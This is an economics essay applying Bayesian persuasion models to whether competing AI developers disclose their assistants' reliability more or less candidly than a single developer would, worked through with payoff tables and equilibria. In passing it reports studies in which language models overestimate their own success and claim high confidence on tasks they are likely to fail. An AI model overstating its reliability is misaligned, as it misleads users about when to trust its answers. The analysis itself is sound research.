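# Does competition between AI assistants over how candidly they report their own reliability leave users worse off than a single assistant?

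## The question as a problem of persuasion

An AI assistant can do one task well and fail at another that looks almost identical, and its developer has a good deal of control over how much users learn about this. The developer decides which test results to publish, and through training it shapes how much confidence the assistant expresses in conversation. Several developers compete for the same users. Information design, the branch of economics that studies what people choose to let others know, includes some models in which competition makes firms more candid and others in which rivals tell people less than a single firm would.

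A user choosing between two assistants to check her contracts would like to know how often each gets contracts like hers right, but she can find only an overall score. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of this gap and illustrates it with a bridge on which safe two-metre spans alternate with dangerous eight-metre ones. An engineer who averages the spans gets five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average she experiences is 6.8 metres. If her limit is six, she should stay off, even though the engineer's average is within it. If she knows where the long spans are, she can use the short ones and skip the rest. Similarly, information about where an assistant fails can make it worth using even when its average performance would not.

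AI providers do compete for this user. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reported that the biggest providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year, based on card data from 174 million consumers.

### Candour is not the same as reliability

An assistant's *reliability* is the probability that it does a given user's task correctly. Its *disclosure policy* is the rule that determines what users learn about that probability, and it can range from silence to full disclosure. In conversation, the relevant measure is *calibration*, or how closely the assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated assistant is right seven times in ten when it states 70% confidence.

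A model that performs well is not necessarily well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked language models, which underlie AI assistants, to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate.

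So developers can compete on how often their assistants fail and on how openly they report the failures that remain. Research on the first kind of competition has produced differing results. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) found settings in which better data representations lower overall accuracy across users once providers compete. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that competition raises the share of users whom at least one provider serves accurately. But it assumes that each user picks a provider whose prediction is right for her, and the woman with the contracts doesn't know which provider that is.

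### A single assistant, with numbers

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model of her difficulty. A *sender* chooses a disclosure policy and commits to it before learning the facts. A *receiver*, who knows the policy, sees what it reveals, draws the correct inference and acts on it. Her probability before the disclosure is her *prior*, and afterwards it is her *posterior*.

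In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can commission an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those implicated are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that 70 per cent are innocent.

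Let the assistant's developer be the sender and the user the receiver. The developer wants the user to adopt the assistant; *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) says designers have an overriding incentive to maximise usage rather than the user's benefit. Suppose the assistant either does her tasks correctly ("reliable") or does not ("unreliable"), and her prior probability that it is reliable is 0.2. She gains 1 from adopting a reliable assistant, loses 1 from adopting an unreliable one, and gets 0 from her *outside option*, which is to use no assistant. She therefore adopts only if her posterior probability reaches 0.5. *User welfare* is the benefit she expects from her choice minus any price she pays, which is zero here.

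Silence gets the developer nothing, because she stays at 0.2 and walks away. Full disclosure wins her 20% of the time. The developer can do better with a policy under which the assistant declares itself reliable whenever it is, and also in some fraction *q* of the cases when it is not. After such a declaration her posterior is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*),

which stays at 0.5 or above as long as *q* is no more than a quarter. At exactly a quarter, she hears the declaration 40% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) and adopts every time she hears it.

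| Disclosure policy | User adopts | Assistant reliable when adopted | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | never | – | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 20% of the time | always | 0.2 |
| Developer's best policy | 40% of the time | half the time | 0 |

No policy can raise adoption above 40%. Her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.2, and she adopts only when her posterior is at least 0.5, so she can adopt at most 0.2/0.5 of the time. For any prior *p* below one half, the rate of false declarations is *p*/(1 − *p*). Yachbes and Tardos (2026) use this rule in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* for an AI sender facing a human user.

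All this depends on *commitment*, the sender's inability to change its policy once it knows the facts. Without it, a developer that found its assistant unreliable would have it declare itself reliable anyway, so the declaration would carry no information and the user would never adopt the assistant. Commitment is a strong assumption, but it has some support here. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) equate it with fixing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and deploying it, because the model then responds by a rule that its developer doesn't adjust to each case. They add that the assumption will fit less well as AI agents carry more state from one session to the next. Among Kamenica and Gentzkow's own cases, the closest parallel to published test results is the medical trial whose design researchers must register before they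 enrol anyone. A developer that runs twenty tests in private and publishes the three best has made no such commitment.

### What is there to lose?

The zero in the table's last row is important to the question about competition. Under the developer's best policy, the user adopts twice as often as she would under full disclosure, but she is no better off than if she had heard nothing, because the gains from her correct adoptions exactly offset the losses from her mistaken ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly found that when a seller designs a product trial, the best trial for the seller leaves the consumer with no surplus.

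A user who draws correct inferences can ignore what any assistant tells her, so she never does worse than she would with no assistant. In this example, the single assistant leaves her no better off than that, so adding a second can't make her worse off. (This doesn't hold for someone who takes confident talk at face value, but the model excludes such users.) An argument that competition harms users in this model therefore needs a case in which a single assistant makes them better off than they would be with none.

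Suppose half of users adopt the assistant if their posterior probability that it is reliable is at least 0.5, while the other half, who have more at stake, require 0.8, and the developer cannot tell them apart. If the developer aims at 0.5, the easier half adopt 40% of the time, which is only 20% adoption overall. If it aims at 0.8, the assistant can falsely declare itself reliable in only one unreliable case in sixteen, but everybody adopts 25% of the time, so the developer prefers this. The demanding users' higher threshold therefore protects the easier half, who now adopt an assistant that is reliable four times in five. This is worth 0.15 to them, close to the 0.2 they would get from full disclosure.

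The user can also gain when her tasks are correlated. Applied here, Yachbes and Tardos's model describes a user who must guess, for each of several tasks, whether the assistant will get it right, and a developer who wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the tasks are independent, she guesses no better than she would from her prior. If they are correlated, the developer's best policy can increase her number of correct guesses by at most 50%. In one six-task example, the gain is about 26%.

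A developer whose interests overlap enough with the user's will be candid with her. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study if his preferred policy puts more than half its weight on the public good, and no study if it puts less.

A simpler case matters most for the argument against competition. Suppose the developer can choose only between silence and full disclosure. It can't use the policy with the one-in-four false declarations, and silence brings no adoption, so it discloses everything. The user gets 0.2 because the developer's options are so limited, and competition might take that gain away.

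### Worse off than under what?

Two benchmarks for "worse off" are in use. The *single-assistant benchmark* is user welfare when one developer offers one assistant. The *merged-owner benchmark* is user welfare when one developer owns all the rival assistants and sets their disclosure jointly.

The two benchmarks differ because a second assistant is useful in itself. With all-or-nothing disclosure and the user who adopts at 0.5, one fully disclosed assistant is worth 0.2 to her. Two assistants under a merged owner, each independently reliable with probability 0.2, are worth 0.36, the chance that at least one is reliable (1 − 0.8²). The owner gets the most adoptions by disclosing both. If rivalry between the two gave her 0.3, it would count as a gain by the first benchmark and a loss by the second. It seems best to reserve the word "harm" for outcomes below 0.2. At 0.2 competition has failed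 to help her, and between 0.2 and 0.36 it has helped her less than it could.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, give an example where the two comparisons lead to different conclusions. One food firm sells genetically modified products and its rival does not. Each can pay for research into the safety of modified food, up to some limit. More evidence helps the first firm a lot and hurts the second a little. In equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing its policy alone, the first investigates up to the limit and the second does no research. A joint owner would have had both investigate to the limit. Rivalry therefore halves the evidence compared with a merged owner, but leaves it unchanged compared with a single firm, because the first firm would have done the same research on its own.

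The merged-owner benchmark isolates the effect of rivalry because it holds the set of products fixed. It is also the right benchmark for judging a merger. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out in *Competition in persuasion*, the slides for a talk on the same work, that blocking a merger can leave consumers less informed. The single-assistant benchmark is the natural one for a user who wonders whether a market with only one assistant would serve her better. In most of the cases that Collina and colleagues simulated, going from one assistant to two raised the user's utility significantly.

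Economists compare amounts of information using the *Blackwell order*, under which one policy is *more informative* than another if every decision maker, whatever her stakes, does at least as well with it. Full disclosure is more informative than the one-in-four policy. A policy that reveals an assistant's failures on contracts and one that reveals its failures on tax returns are not comparable, since each suits a different user. A setting is *Blackwell-connected* if each sender alone can bring about any feasible outcome more informative than the one the others' signals produce. Two firms are in such a setting if each can order any number of independent repeats of the same test, but not if each can test only its own product. Gentzkow and Kamenica proved that Blackwell-connectedness is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, whatever the senders want, a merged owner is never more informative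 than rivals who don't randomise.

The guarantee does not carry over to adding senders. Suppose two firms can order repeats of a test. Both rank two repeats second, but one firm's first choice is zero and the other's is one. On their own, they end up with more than two. If a third firm that doesn't care about the number happens to run two, the others are content to stop there, so adding a sender has reduced the information. Gentzkow and Kamenica rule this out for the least informative equilibria by also requiring that all senders have access to the same signals. In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Li and Norman (2018) examined a version of the model in which adding senders never reduces information, and showed that this result can fail if senders move in sequence, randomise, or cannot correlate their signals freely.

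### The argument that competition lowers welfare

With those pieces in place, the argument can be stated in five premises.

1. Each assistant reports only on its own reliability.
2. Disclosure is all or nothing.
3. Candour loses users: whatever its rivals do, a developer that discloses loses more users to them than it wins from the outside option.
4. Users cannot check an assistant's claims before relying on it, and they infer little from its silence.
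5. Nobody else supplies the information.

Every developer therefore stays silent. If a single developer or a merged owner would have disclosed, competition leaves users with less information, and some of them end up worse off. Gentzkow and Kamenica's example of two drug makers has this structure, so the argument is at least coherent. Whether it describes AI assistants depends on its premises, some of which are more secure than others.

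If developers are not restricted to self-reports, one can gain by publishing its rival's failures, so they no longer all stay silent. The all-or-nothing premise gives the single assistant's developer a reason to disclose fully, and it stops rivals from outbidding each other in small steps. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, Au and Kawai (2020) found that when senders can disclose as much or as little as they like about their own quality, each discloses more as the number of senders grows.

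Whether candour loses users depends on who the users are. If everyone is like the woman who adopts only at 0.5, it doesn't, because a silent assistant attracts nobody, so both rivals disclose and she gets the full 0.36. A developer benefits from staying silent only if enough people will use some assistant regardless, because those are the users it can lose by admitting to failures.

The argument also requires users to believe a developer's disclosures without being able to check them, and these two requirements are in tension. If users did not believe the disclosures, the single assistant would have nothing credible to offer, and competition could not make them worse off by removing it. Published test results can satisfy both requirements if the developer commits to the test in advance and users cannot easily repeat it. Confidence expressed in conversation is less likely to satisfy both.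 *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) found that a model claimed high confidence on 56% of tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and a developer without rivals has reasons to let its assistant do the same.

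## Assistants that can report only on themselves

Gentzkow and Kamenica open their paper with an example of two drug companies that each make one drug. Each drug has a 0.2 chance of high efficacy for any given patient, independently across patients and drugs, and otherwise has low efficacy. Half the patients always buy the drug with the higher expected efficacy, and the other half buy that drug only if the probability that it works well for them exceeds 0.5. Each company wants as many buyers as possible, and the two simultaneously choose whether to tell patients nothing about their own drug or let each patient learn exactly how well it will work for her. In the only equilibrium, neither company discloses anything, although both would sell more if both disclosed.

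The example applies almost unchanged to two AI assistants. Each is reliable for a given user with probability 0.2. Half the users are *captive*, meaning they will use one assistant or the other whatever they learn, perhaps because their employers expect it. The other half are *choosy*, and use an assistant only if the probability that it is reliable for them exceeds 0.5. Each developer either stays silent or publishes results detailed enough for every user to see whether its assistant is reliable for them. The table gives each assistant's share of all users, with assistant 1's share first.

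| | Assistant 2 silent | Assistant 2 discloses |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant 1 silent** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| **Assistant 1 discloses** | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

If both assistants are silent, users have no reason to prefer either. The captive half split evenly, which gives each developer 0.25, and the choosy half use neither.

If only assistant 1 discloses, 20% of users learn that it is reliable for them. All of these users, both captive and choosy, choose it, so its share is 0.20. The other 80% learn that it will fail them. The captive half of this group chooses the silent assistant, because a 0.2 chance of reliability is better than certain failure, so the silent assistant's share is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

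If both disclose, the captive half of users again split evenly, which gives each developer 0.25. A choosy user adopts if at least one assistant is reliable for her, which happens with probability 0.36. Choosy users therefore add 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 in total, or 0.09 per developer, bringing each developer to 0.34.

A developer therefore gets more adoption by staying silent, whatever its rival does. Silence yields 0.25 rather than 0.20 if the rival is silent, and 0.40 rather than 0.34 if the rival discloses. A developer that discloses loses 0.15 in captive users and gains only 0.10 in choosy users if the rival is silent, or 0.09 if the rival discloses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. A single owner of both assistants would disclose for both, because that raises total adoption from 0.50 to 0.68.

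### What the silence costs users

Gentzkow and Kamenica state that competition lowers consumer welfare in their example, but they don't calculate by how much. The figures below are not theirs and need a further assumption about what the outcomes are worth. Suppose a reliable assistant is worth 1 to any user and an unreliable one is worth 0. The outside option is worth 0 to captive users and 0.5 to choosy users, which is why choosy users require a probability of reliability above 0.5.

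| | Captive users | Choosy users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two silent rivals | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A single assistant, which discloses | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Two assistants, one of which discloses | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| A merged owner, which discloses for both | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

A single developer discloses because doing so gains users and loses none. The captive half use its assistant either way, and disclosure adds the choosy users for whom it is reliable, so adoption rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Those added users get 1 instead of 0.5, which raises the average among all choosy users to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

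Competition leaves users at 0.35, which is 0.05 below the single-assistant benchmark and therefore harm in the strict sense. It is also 0.17 below the merged-owner benchmark. More than two thirds of that 0.17 comes from the value of having a second assistant that users have been told about.

Only choosy users are harmed. A captive user with a single assistant has a 0.20 chance of ending up with a reliable one whether or not its developer discloses, because she has no alternative. Her chance is the same with two assistants if neither developer discloses. If one does, she uses that assistant if it suits her and tries the other if it doesn't, which raises her chance to 0.36. A second disclosure doesn't raise it further.

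### A third assistant, or better ones

The dilemma is fragile. Gentzkow and Kamenica consider only two firms, but the same arithmetic applies to more, and users of AI assistants can choose among more than two.

Suppose a third, identical assistant enters the market. If no developer discloses, each gets a third of the captive half, or about 0.17 of the market. A developer that discloses alone still gets 0.20, since everyone for whom its assistant is reliable will choose it. One developer therefore discloses, and the other two don't, because a second discloser would get only 0.18, while a developer that stays silent gets 0.20. Users average 0.48 in this equilibrium, compared with 0.40 under a single assistant and 0.62 if one owner controlled all three. In another equilibrium, each developer discloses at random, about 31% of the time, and users average 0.46. Users are better off in both equilibria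 than with a single assistant, whereas two rivals in the same market left them worse off.

The dilemma also depends on how reliable the assistants are. If each were reliable for 30% of users instead of 20%, a developer with a silent rival would get 0.30 by disclosing and 0.25 by staying silent. If the rival disclosed, the developer would get about 0.38 by disclosing and 0.35 by staying silent. Both developers would therefore disclose, and there would be no dilemma.

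Both results follow from one condition. As long as the chance of reliability is below a half, all the developers can stay silent only if

(share of captive users) / (number of assistants) ≥ chance that an assistant is reliable.

With two assistants and half the users captive, the left side is 0.25. If reliability is 0.2, no more than five assistants could all stay silent, even if every user were captive. If reliability is above 0.5, even choosy users adopt an assistant they know nothing about, and the assistants can't all stay silent for a different reason. Disclosure drives captive users away only because it usually reveals that the assistant is unreliable for them, which is no longer the usual result when the assistant is reliable for most users.

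The third premise of the argument, that candour loses users, is therefore most plausible for tasks at which assistants mostly fail, in a market with few rivals and many users who will adopt an assistant regardless. Reliability here means reliability at the particular task, since an assistant that handles most requests well may still fail at most contracts of an unusual kind. If developers decide task by task what to publish, we would expect under this model that they stay silent about the hard tasks and are candid about the easy ones. The model allows only full disclosure or none. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* showed that when senders can also disclose partially, each sender's disclosure approaches completeness as the number of rivals grows without limit.

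### When a merged owner cannot be more informative

An example can show that competition may reduce information, but not how often this happens. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that rivals who don't randomise are guaranteed to be no less informative than a merged owner, whatever the senders' preferences, if and only if the setting is Blackwell-connected. Their theorem applies to senders who choose their signals simultaneously, publicly and at no cost, without private knowledge of the facts. A merged owner would choose the outcome that maximises the senders' total payoff, called the *collusive outcome*, and the theorem assumes there is only one.

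One direction can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the collusive outcome were more informative than some equilibrium. Because it gives the senders a higher total payoff, at least one of them must strictly prefer it. In a Blackwell-connected setting, that sender can supply the missing information alone, whatever the others are doing. She would therefore do so, which contradicts the assumption that the less informative outcome was an equilibrium.

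For the other direction, suppose the setting is not connected. Then there is some more informative outcome that one sender cannot reach, given what the others reveal. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct preferences under which all the other senders are indifferent, and this one gets a payoff of 1 for the outcome she can't reach, 0 for adding nothing and −1 for anything else. She therefore adds nothing, while a single owner of all the senders would choose the more informative outcome.

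Those preferences are rather contrived. A developer that cares only about whether users adopt its assistant may never have them, and Gentzkow and Kamenica leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough when senders care only about what the receiver does. So the "only if" half of the theorem is less worrying for users than it may sound. In a setting that isn't connected, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome depends on demand.

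The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because "no less informative" includes outcomes that can't be ranked against each other. A merged owner might publish its assistants' failures on contracts, for example, while rivals published theirs on tax returns. The theorem allows this, although a user with contracts to check is worse off under competition. It rules out such cases only if every pair of feasible outcomes can also be ranked. If we replace the Blackwell order with one user's welfare, the theorem guarantees that she is at least as well off under competition, but only if each sender alone can bring about any feasible outcome she would prefer. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that this stretches the condition's plausibility.

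Self-reports fail the condition because assistant 1's developer can't reveal anything about assistant 2. If both developers are silent, assistant 1's developer can't let users learn how good assistant 2 is. Self-reports also fail a milder condition, that each sender can reveal at least as much as any feasible outcome does. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that this milder condition is enough for senders who always want more information revealed, or always less.

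By contrast, the setting is connected if each sender can choose only between silence and revealing everything about every product. Something close to this would hold if the two assistants always failed the same users. A report on one would then also be a report on the other, so the discloser's captive users would have no better assistant to switch to. Each developer would get 0.30 after a disclosure and 0.25 without one, so they would not both stay silent. The dilemma therefore depends on the assistants sometimes failing different users.

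Gentzkow and Kamenica's example of two news organisations shows another way to end mutual silence. Each organisation decides whether to publish a story quickly or check it first. Checking produces better information, but the length of the delay also reveals whether the firm's reporters are any good, and only a quarter of them are. Both firms rush if they care mostly about which one readers will think is better, but both check if they care enough about informing the public. Concern for users can likewise lead developers of assistants to disclose. In the two-assistant game, a developer would break the mutual silence if it gave average user welfare about 0.4 times the weight it gives its own market share. To keep disclosing after its rival had disclosed, it would need to give user welfare 1.5 times the weight of market share.

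### Reporting on a rival

Suppose each developer may also publish results for the other's assistant. If neither has published anything, developer 1 can raise its share from 0.25 to 0.40 by publishing assistant 2's results and withholding its own. That leaves developer 2 with 0.20, so it does better by publishing assistant 1's results in return, and both end up with 0.34. Neither then gains by withdrawing what it published, because its own share would fall to 0.20. Full disclosure is the only stable outcome, and users get 0.52, the same as they would get from a merged owner.

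The developers also end up better off than they were when silent. They had held back because each disclosure about their own assistants sends captive users to the rival, but a disclosure about the rival's assistant brings captive users in.

The same distinction determines whether a merger can leave people better informed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's drug example, a merger can't do so if each company can commission any number of trials covering both drugs, but it can for some patterns of demand if each company can test only its own drug. To judge a merger between AI developers by its effect on information, a competition authority would first need to know whether each developer can test the other's assistant or only its own.

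The premise that assistants can report only on themselves looks weak for published test results, even without testers who report on all assistants. A developer can buy access to a rival's assistant and test it on the same contracts as its own. The premise is much stronger for confidence expressed in conversation, because an assistant can tell the user how sure it is of its own answer but has no comparable information about the answer another assistant would have given. However, users also have less reason to believe what they are told in conversation.

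Commitment also matters for comparative results. If a developer runs many tests on its rival and publishes only the ones the rival fails, users don't get the full disclosure that the calculation requires.

### Moving in turn, randomising and separate tests

If developers can test each other, the setting is closer to the one in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), where every sender can run any test and make its results depend in any way on the results of the others' tests. That setting is Blackwell-connected. Li and Norman (2018) showed that an extra sender can reduce information in this setting if any one of three assumptions is dropped, and all three are doubtful for AI assistants.

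One assumption is that senders move simultaneously, but AI developers publish results with each release and can read what their rivals have already published. *Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) shows how adding a sender can hurt the user when senders move in turn. In its example, two senders report on one yes-or-no fact, which might be whether a certain kind of work is safe to hand to an AI. The user initially puts the probability that it is safe at 0.8. On its own, the first sender would choose a test that leaves her certain it is safe 60% of the time and at a probability of one half otherwise. The second sender moves last and prefers to have her at two thirds. If the first sender left her at one half, the second would publish further results that moved her either to zero or to two thirds. The first sender anticipates this and chooses a test that leaves her at two thirds instead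 of one half. She is then certain only 40% of the time, so she learns less than she would from the first sender alone.

The result reverses if the senders move in the opposite order. The sender who used to move first now moves last, and would respond to any remaining doubt in the way that is worst for the other sender, who therefore reveals everything at the outset. Li and Norman proved more generally that, apart from knife-edge cases, adding a sender who moves before everyone else can't make the outcome less informative. No equally general result holds for a sender added later. They also found that giving a sender extra turns before its last one changes nothing, except that a sender may benefit from moving first. Users may therefore learn no more from a long exchange of test results between developers than from one round, although the model assumes that a sender can convey as much as it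 likes in a single turn.

Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when senders move in turn, each may also hold back information it would like users to have, because it expects others to respond with something worse. With the numbers above, this wouldn't keep two developers silent if they could test each other, because even the worst response leaves the developer who discloses first with 0.34, which is better than the 0.25 it gets from silence.

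The theorem also assumes that nobody randomises. In its proof, a sender adds exactly the missing information, which she can't do without knowing what the others will reveal. Suppose two developers can each order repeats of the same test, and one wants users to see exactly three. If the other tosses a coin to decide between ordering one repeat and two, the first can't guarantee a total of three. I would not put much weight on this for published results, since a developer can usually wait to see what its rival has published. But then the developers are moving sequentially, and the earlier problem returns.

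The remaining assumption concerns correlation between tests. When two developers report on the same public set of questions, one can choose to reveal exactly the cases that the other's report left unclear. They can't do this as precisely if each runs its own tests on its own sample, because the results contain separate noise. Li and Norman's examples show that information can be lost with separate tests too. In each of their examples of randomising or of separate tests, however, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists alongside the bad one. This is only partly reassuring, because full disclosure is always an equilibrium with two or more senders in the rich setting. It is an equilibrium even if every sender hates it, since no sender can take back what another has revealed.

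### Rivals with opposed interests

Two developers competing for the same users might be expected to reveal everything between them. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a result of this kind. Their senders have *zero-sum* preferences, meaning that whatever one gains the others lose, and they run separate tests with independent noise. When the fact in question is yes-or-no, every equilibrium reveals it completely unless the senders are indifferent to everything that could be revealed. When there are more than two possibilities, the same holds for almost all zero-sum preferences.

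The reasoning is easiest to follow in one of Ravindran and Cui's own cases, which has two lobbyists. A politician will vote to restrict a chemical if she thinks it at least as likely as not to be harmful. A consumer advocate wants the restriction and an industry lobbyist doesn't. If the industry's study sometimes leaves the politician in doubt, the advocate can commission a study that always reports harm when the chemical is harmful, and very rarely when it is harmless. A report of harm from that study outweighs any doubt the industry's study has left. The advocate then wins every time the chemical is harmful and occasionally when it isn't, which is a better result for the advocate than if the politician knew the truth. The industry lobbyist does correspondingly worse than under full disclosure, which he could have brought about by revealing everything himself. So no equilibrium can leave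 the politician in doubt.

This argument avoids two of the difficulties above, because it doesn't need correlated tests and still holds when the senders have some private information. It is also less threatened by senders taking turns. Wu (2021), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, found that full disclosure is always an equilibrium when there are two senders whose payoffs sum to a constant, although Ravindran and Cui show that there can be others.

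The argument does need a wide enough choice of tests. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, the receiver starts at a probability of 0.5, and either sender alone would choose a test that moves her to roughly a quarter or three quarters. When both senders are present, each chooses a test that moves her by little more than one percentage point, so she learns less from two opposed senders than from either alone. This happens because each sender gains only if she ends up at certain exact beliefs, and the other's tiny test is enough to move her away from them. The example is artificial, and the problem largely disappears if each sender can either reveal everything or repeat one standard test as often as it likes. Developers who can run a benchmark again on more questions seem closer to that case.

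Developers' interests are not zero-sum when some users might adopt no assistant. In the two-assistant game, total adoption ranges from 0.50 to 0.68, depending on which assistants disclose. Ravindran and Cui show that disclosure is nearly complete when preferences are nearly zero-sum, but that when preferences are further from zero-sum, adding a sender can again reduce information. Their finding of nearly complete disclosure therefore looks most relevant to a saturated market, where almost everyone uses some assistant and developers can gain users only from each other.

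Even when the developers' interests are exactly opposed, competition ensures disclosure only if each developer can report on the other. Interests are exactly opposed when every user in the two-assistant game is captive, because the two market shares then always sum to one. If each developer can report only on itself, disclosing against a silent rival lowers its share from 0.50 to 0.20, and staying silent against a disclosing rival raises its share from 0.50 to 0.80. Both therefore stay silent, and users learn nothing. Competition does not make these users worse off, since a single assistant would also have given them an average welfare of 0.20. In the example, competition does harm only if some users are choosy, because they would have adopted an assistant on good news and now never hear any. At least 40% of the market must also be captive, or the developers would not both stay silent. Average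 welfare therefore never falls more than 0.06 below what a single assistant would provide, and the loss shrinks to zero as the choosy users disappear.

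## Partial disclosure, and what prices change

The two developers in the drug-company game stayed silent because each could choose only between revealing nothing and revealing everything. They no longer both stay silent once they can reveal something in between. Suppose developer 1 publishes results that show 5% of users that its assistant will fail them and show the other 95% nothing further. For that 95%, the probability that assistant 1 is reliable rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The rise is small, but assistant 2 is still at 0.2, so every captive user among them now prefers assistant 1. Developer 1's market share rises from 0.25 to 0.475. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues use the same step in *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (2025) to rule out mutual silence among any number of senders.

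A developer can partially disclose its assistant's reliability in many ways. For example, it can publish results for some kinds of task and leave out others, or report broad grades instead of exact success rates. The premise that disclosure is all or nothing is therefore hard to defend as a description of what developers can do.

When every user is captive, full disclosure by both developers isn't stable either, because each could still gain by disclosing nothing. So under *graded disclosure*, where each developer chooses how much to reveal about its own assistant, the outcome has to lie somewhere between no disclosure and full disclosure.

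### Two assistants, and users who must pick one

Boleslavsky and Cotton (2012), in *Grade Inflation and Education Quality*, solved this game for two schools. Each school decides how finely to grade, and an evaluator gives a prize to whichever graduate she thinks is more likely to be of high ability. If the schools are equally good and at most half their graduates have high ability, the game has one equilibrium, in which each school grades so that the evaluator's posterior is spread evenly between zero and twice her prior. For two assistants, each with a reliability of 0.2, users' posteriors are therefore uniform between 0 and 0.4.

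It is easy to check that neither developer can improve on this. If the rival's posterior is uniform on [0, 0.4], a user whose posterior for assistant 1 is *x* chooses it with probability *x*/0.4, or with certainty if *x* is above 0.4. Developer 1 can spread *x* out however it likes, but the average has to stay at 0.2. Its share of users is therefore at most

0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5,

and the uniform policy already gives it a half. Posteriors above 0.4 would be wasteful, because 0.4 is enough to win every time. In later work Boleslavsky and Cotton compare this kind of game to an auction in which everyone pays their bid. Here the bids are posteriors, and the prior fixes the average bid.

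Each assistant might give every user a score between 0% and 40%. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, since an assistant would be reliable for exactly 30% of the users it scored at 30%. But no user would see a score above 40%, even one for whom the assistant was certain to be reliable. An assistant can therefore be well calibrated and still leave out most of what a full test would show.

The user picks the higher of two scores, which on average is two thirds of the way up the range, so her welfare is 0.267. She would get 0.20 from a single assistant, whatever its developer disclosed, and 0.36 from two that fully disclosed their reliability. Competition therefore gives her about 42% of the gain she would get from having two fully disclosed assistants instead of one.

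Competition serves users better when the assistants are more reliable. If each assistant were reliable for 70% of users, both developers would reserve a top score for users whom their assistant was certain to serve well, and each would give that score to 57% of users. User welfare would be 0.89, compared with 0.70 from a single assistant and 0.91 under full disclosure. As in the all-or-nothing game, developers withhold the most information about tasks at which their assistants usually fail.

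### The mixed market again

In the earlier example of harm, half the users were captive and half were choosy. A single candid developer gave users an average of 0.40, and two silent rivals gave them 0.35. Graded disclosure changes both figures.

A single developer no longer has a reason to be candid. Its captive users will stay whatever they learn, so it designs its disclosure only for the choosy half. It does best with the one-in-four policy described earlier, which brings 40% of users to a posterior of 0.5 (strictly, slightly above 0.5). Its market share is then 0.70, compared with 0.60 under full disclosure. Choosy users get 0.50, no more than their outside option, and captive users get 0.20, so the average is 0.35.

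That is also the lowest average that two rivals of the same quality could produce, because users would get it even if they ignored every disclosure. Competition therefore can't leave users worse off than the single assistant does, and the earlier loss of 0.05 disappears.

How much the rivals improve on 0.35 depends on the posteriors they produce in equilibrium. In a symmetric equilibrium, each assistant must win users at a rate proportional to the posterior it produces, as in the captive case, but now a posterior above 0.5 also attracts choosy users. About 82% of an assistant's posteriors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, and the other 18% lie between 0.5 and 0.61. Neither developer uses the range from 0.25 to 0.5, because a posterior there wins no more captive users than 0.25 does and is still too low for the choosy ones.

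| Graded disclosure | Captive users | Choosy users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single assistant | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| Two rivals | 0.291 | 0.518 | 0.404 |
| A merged owner of both | 0.320 | 0.500 | 0.410 |

The merged owner in the last row reports separately on each assistant, using the single developer's policy for both. Competition raises average user welfare by 0.054 compared with a single assistant but lowers it by 0.006 compared with the merged owner, although the choosy half of users does better under competition than under the merged owner. These mixed-market figures are unpublished calculations and should be checked against Au and Kawai's full treatment of graded disclosure.

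The floor argument fails if a single assistant gives users a benefit that they could lose. That was the case when half the users required a posterior of 0.5 and the other half 0.8, and the half with the lower threshold got a benefit of 0.15. But the same method suggests competition helps there too. In a symmetric equilibrium, each assistant reveals failure to about 78% of users and brings the rest to posteriors between 0.8 and 1. The lower-threshold half then gets a benefit of at least 0.32, more than double what it got from the single assistant.

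Graded disclosure, which gives developers finer control, still leaves some users worse off than all-or-nothing disclosure. The woman in the first section, who adopts only at 0.5 and has no captive users around her, got 0.2 from one assistant and 0.36 from two when disclosure was all or nothing. With graded disclosure, she gets nothing from a single assistant. *Limited Capacity in Project Selection* (Boleslavsky and Cotton, 2015) analyses the equivalent game with two applicants for funding, and its equilibrium gives her about 0.14 from two competing assistants, so she benefits only if assistants compete.

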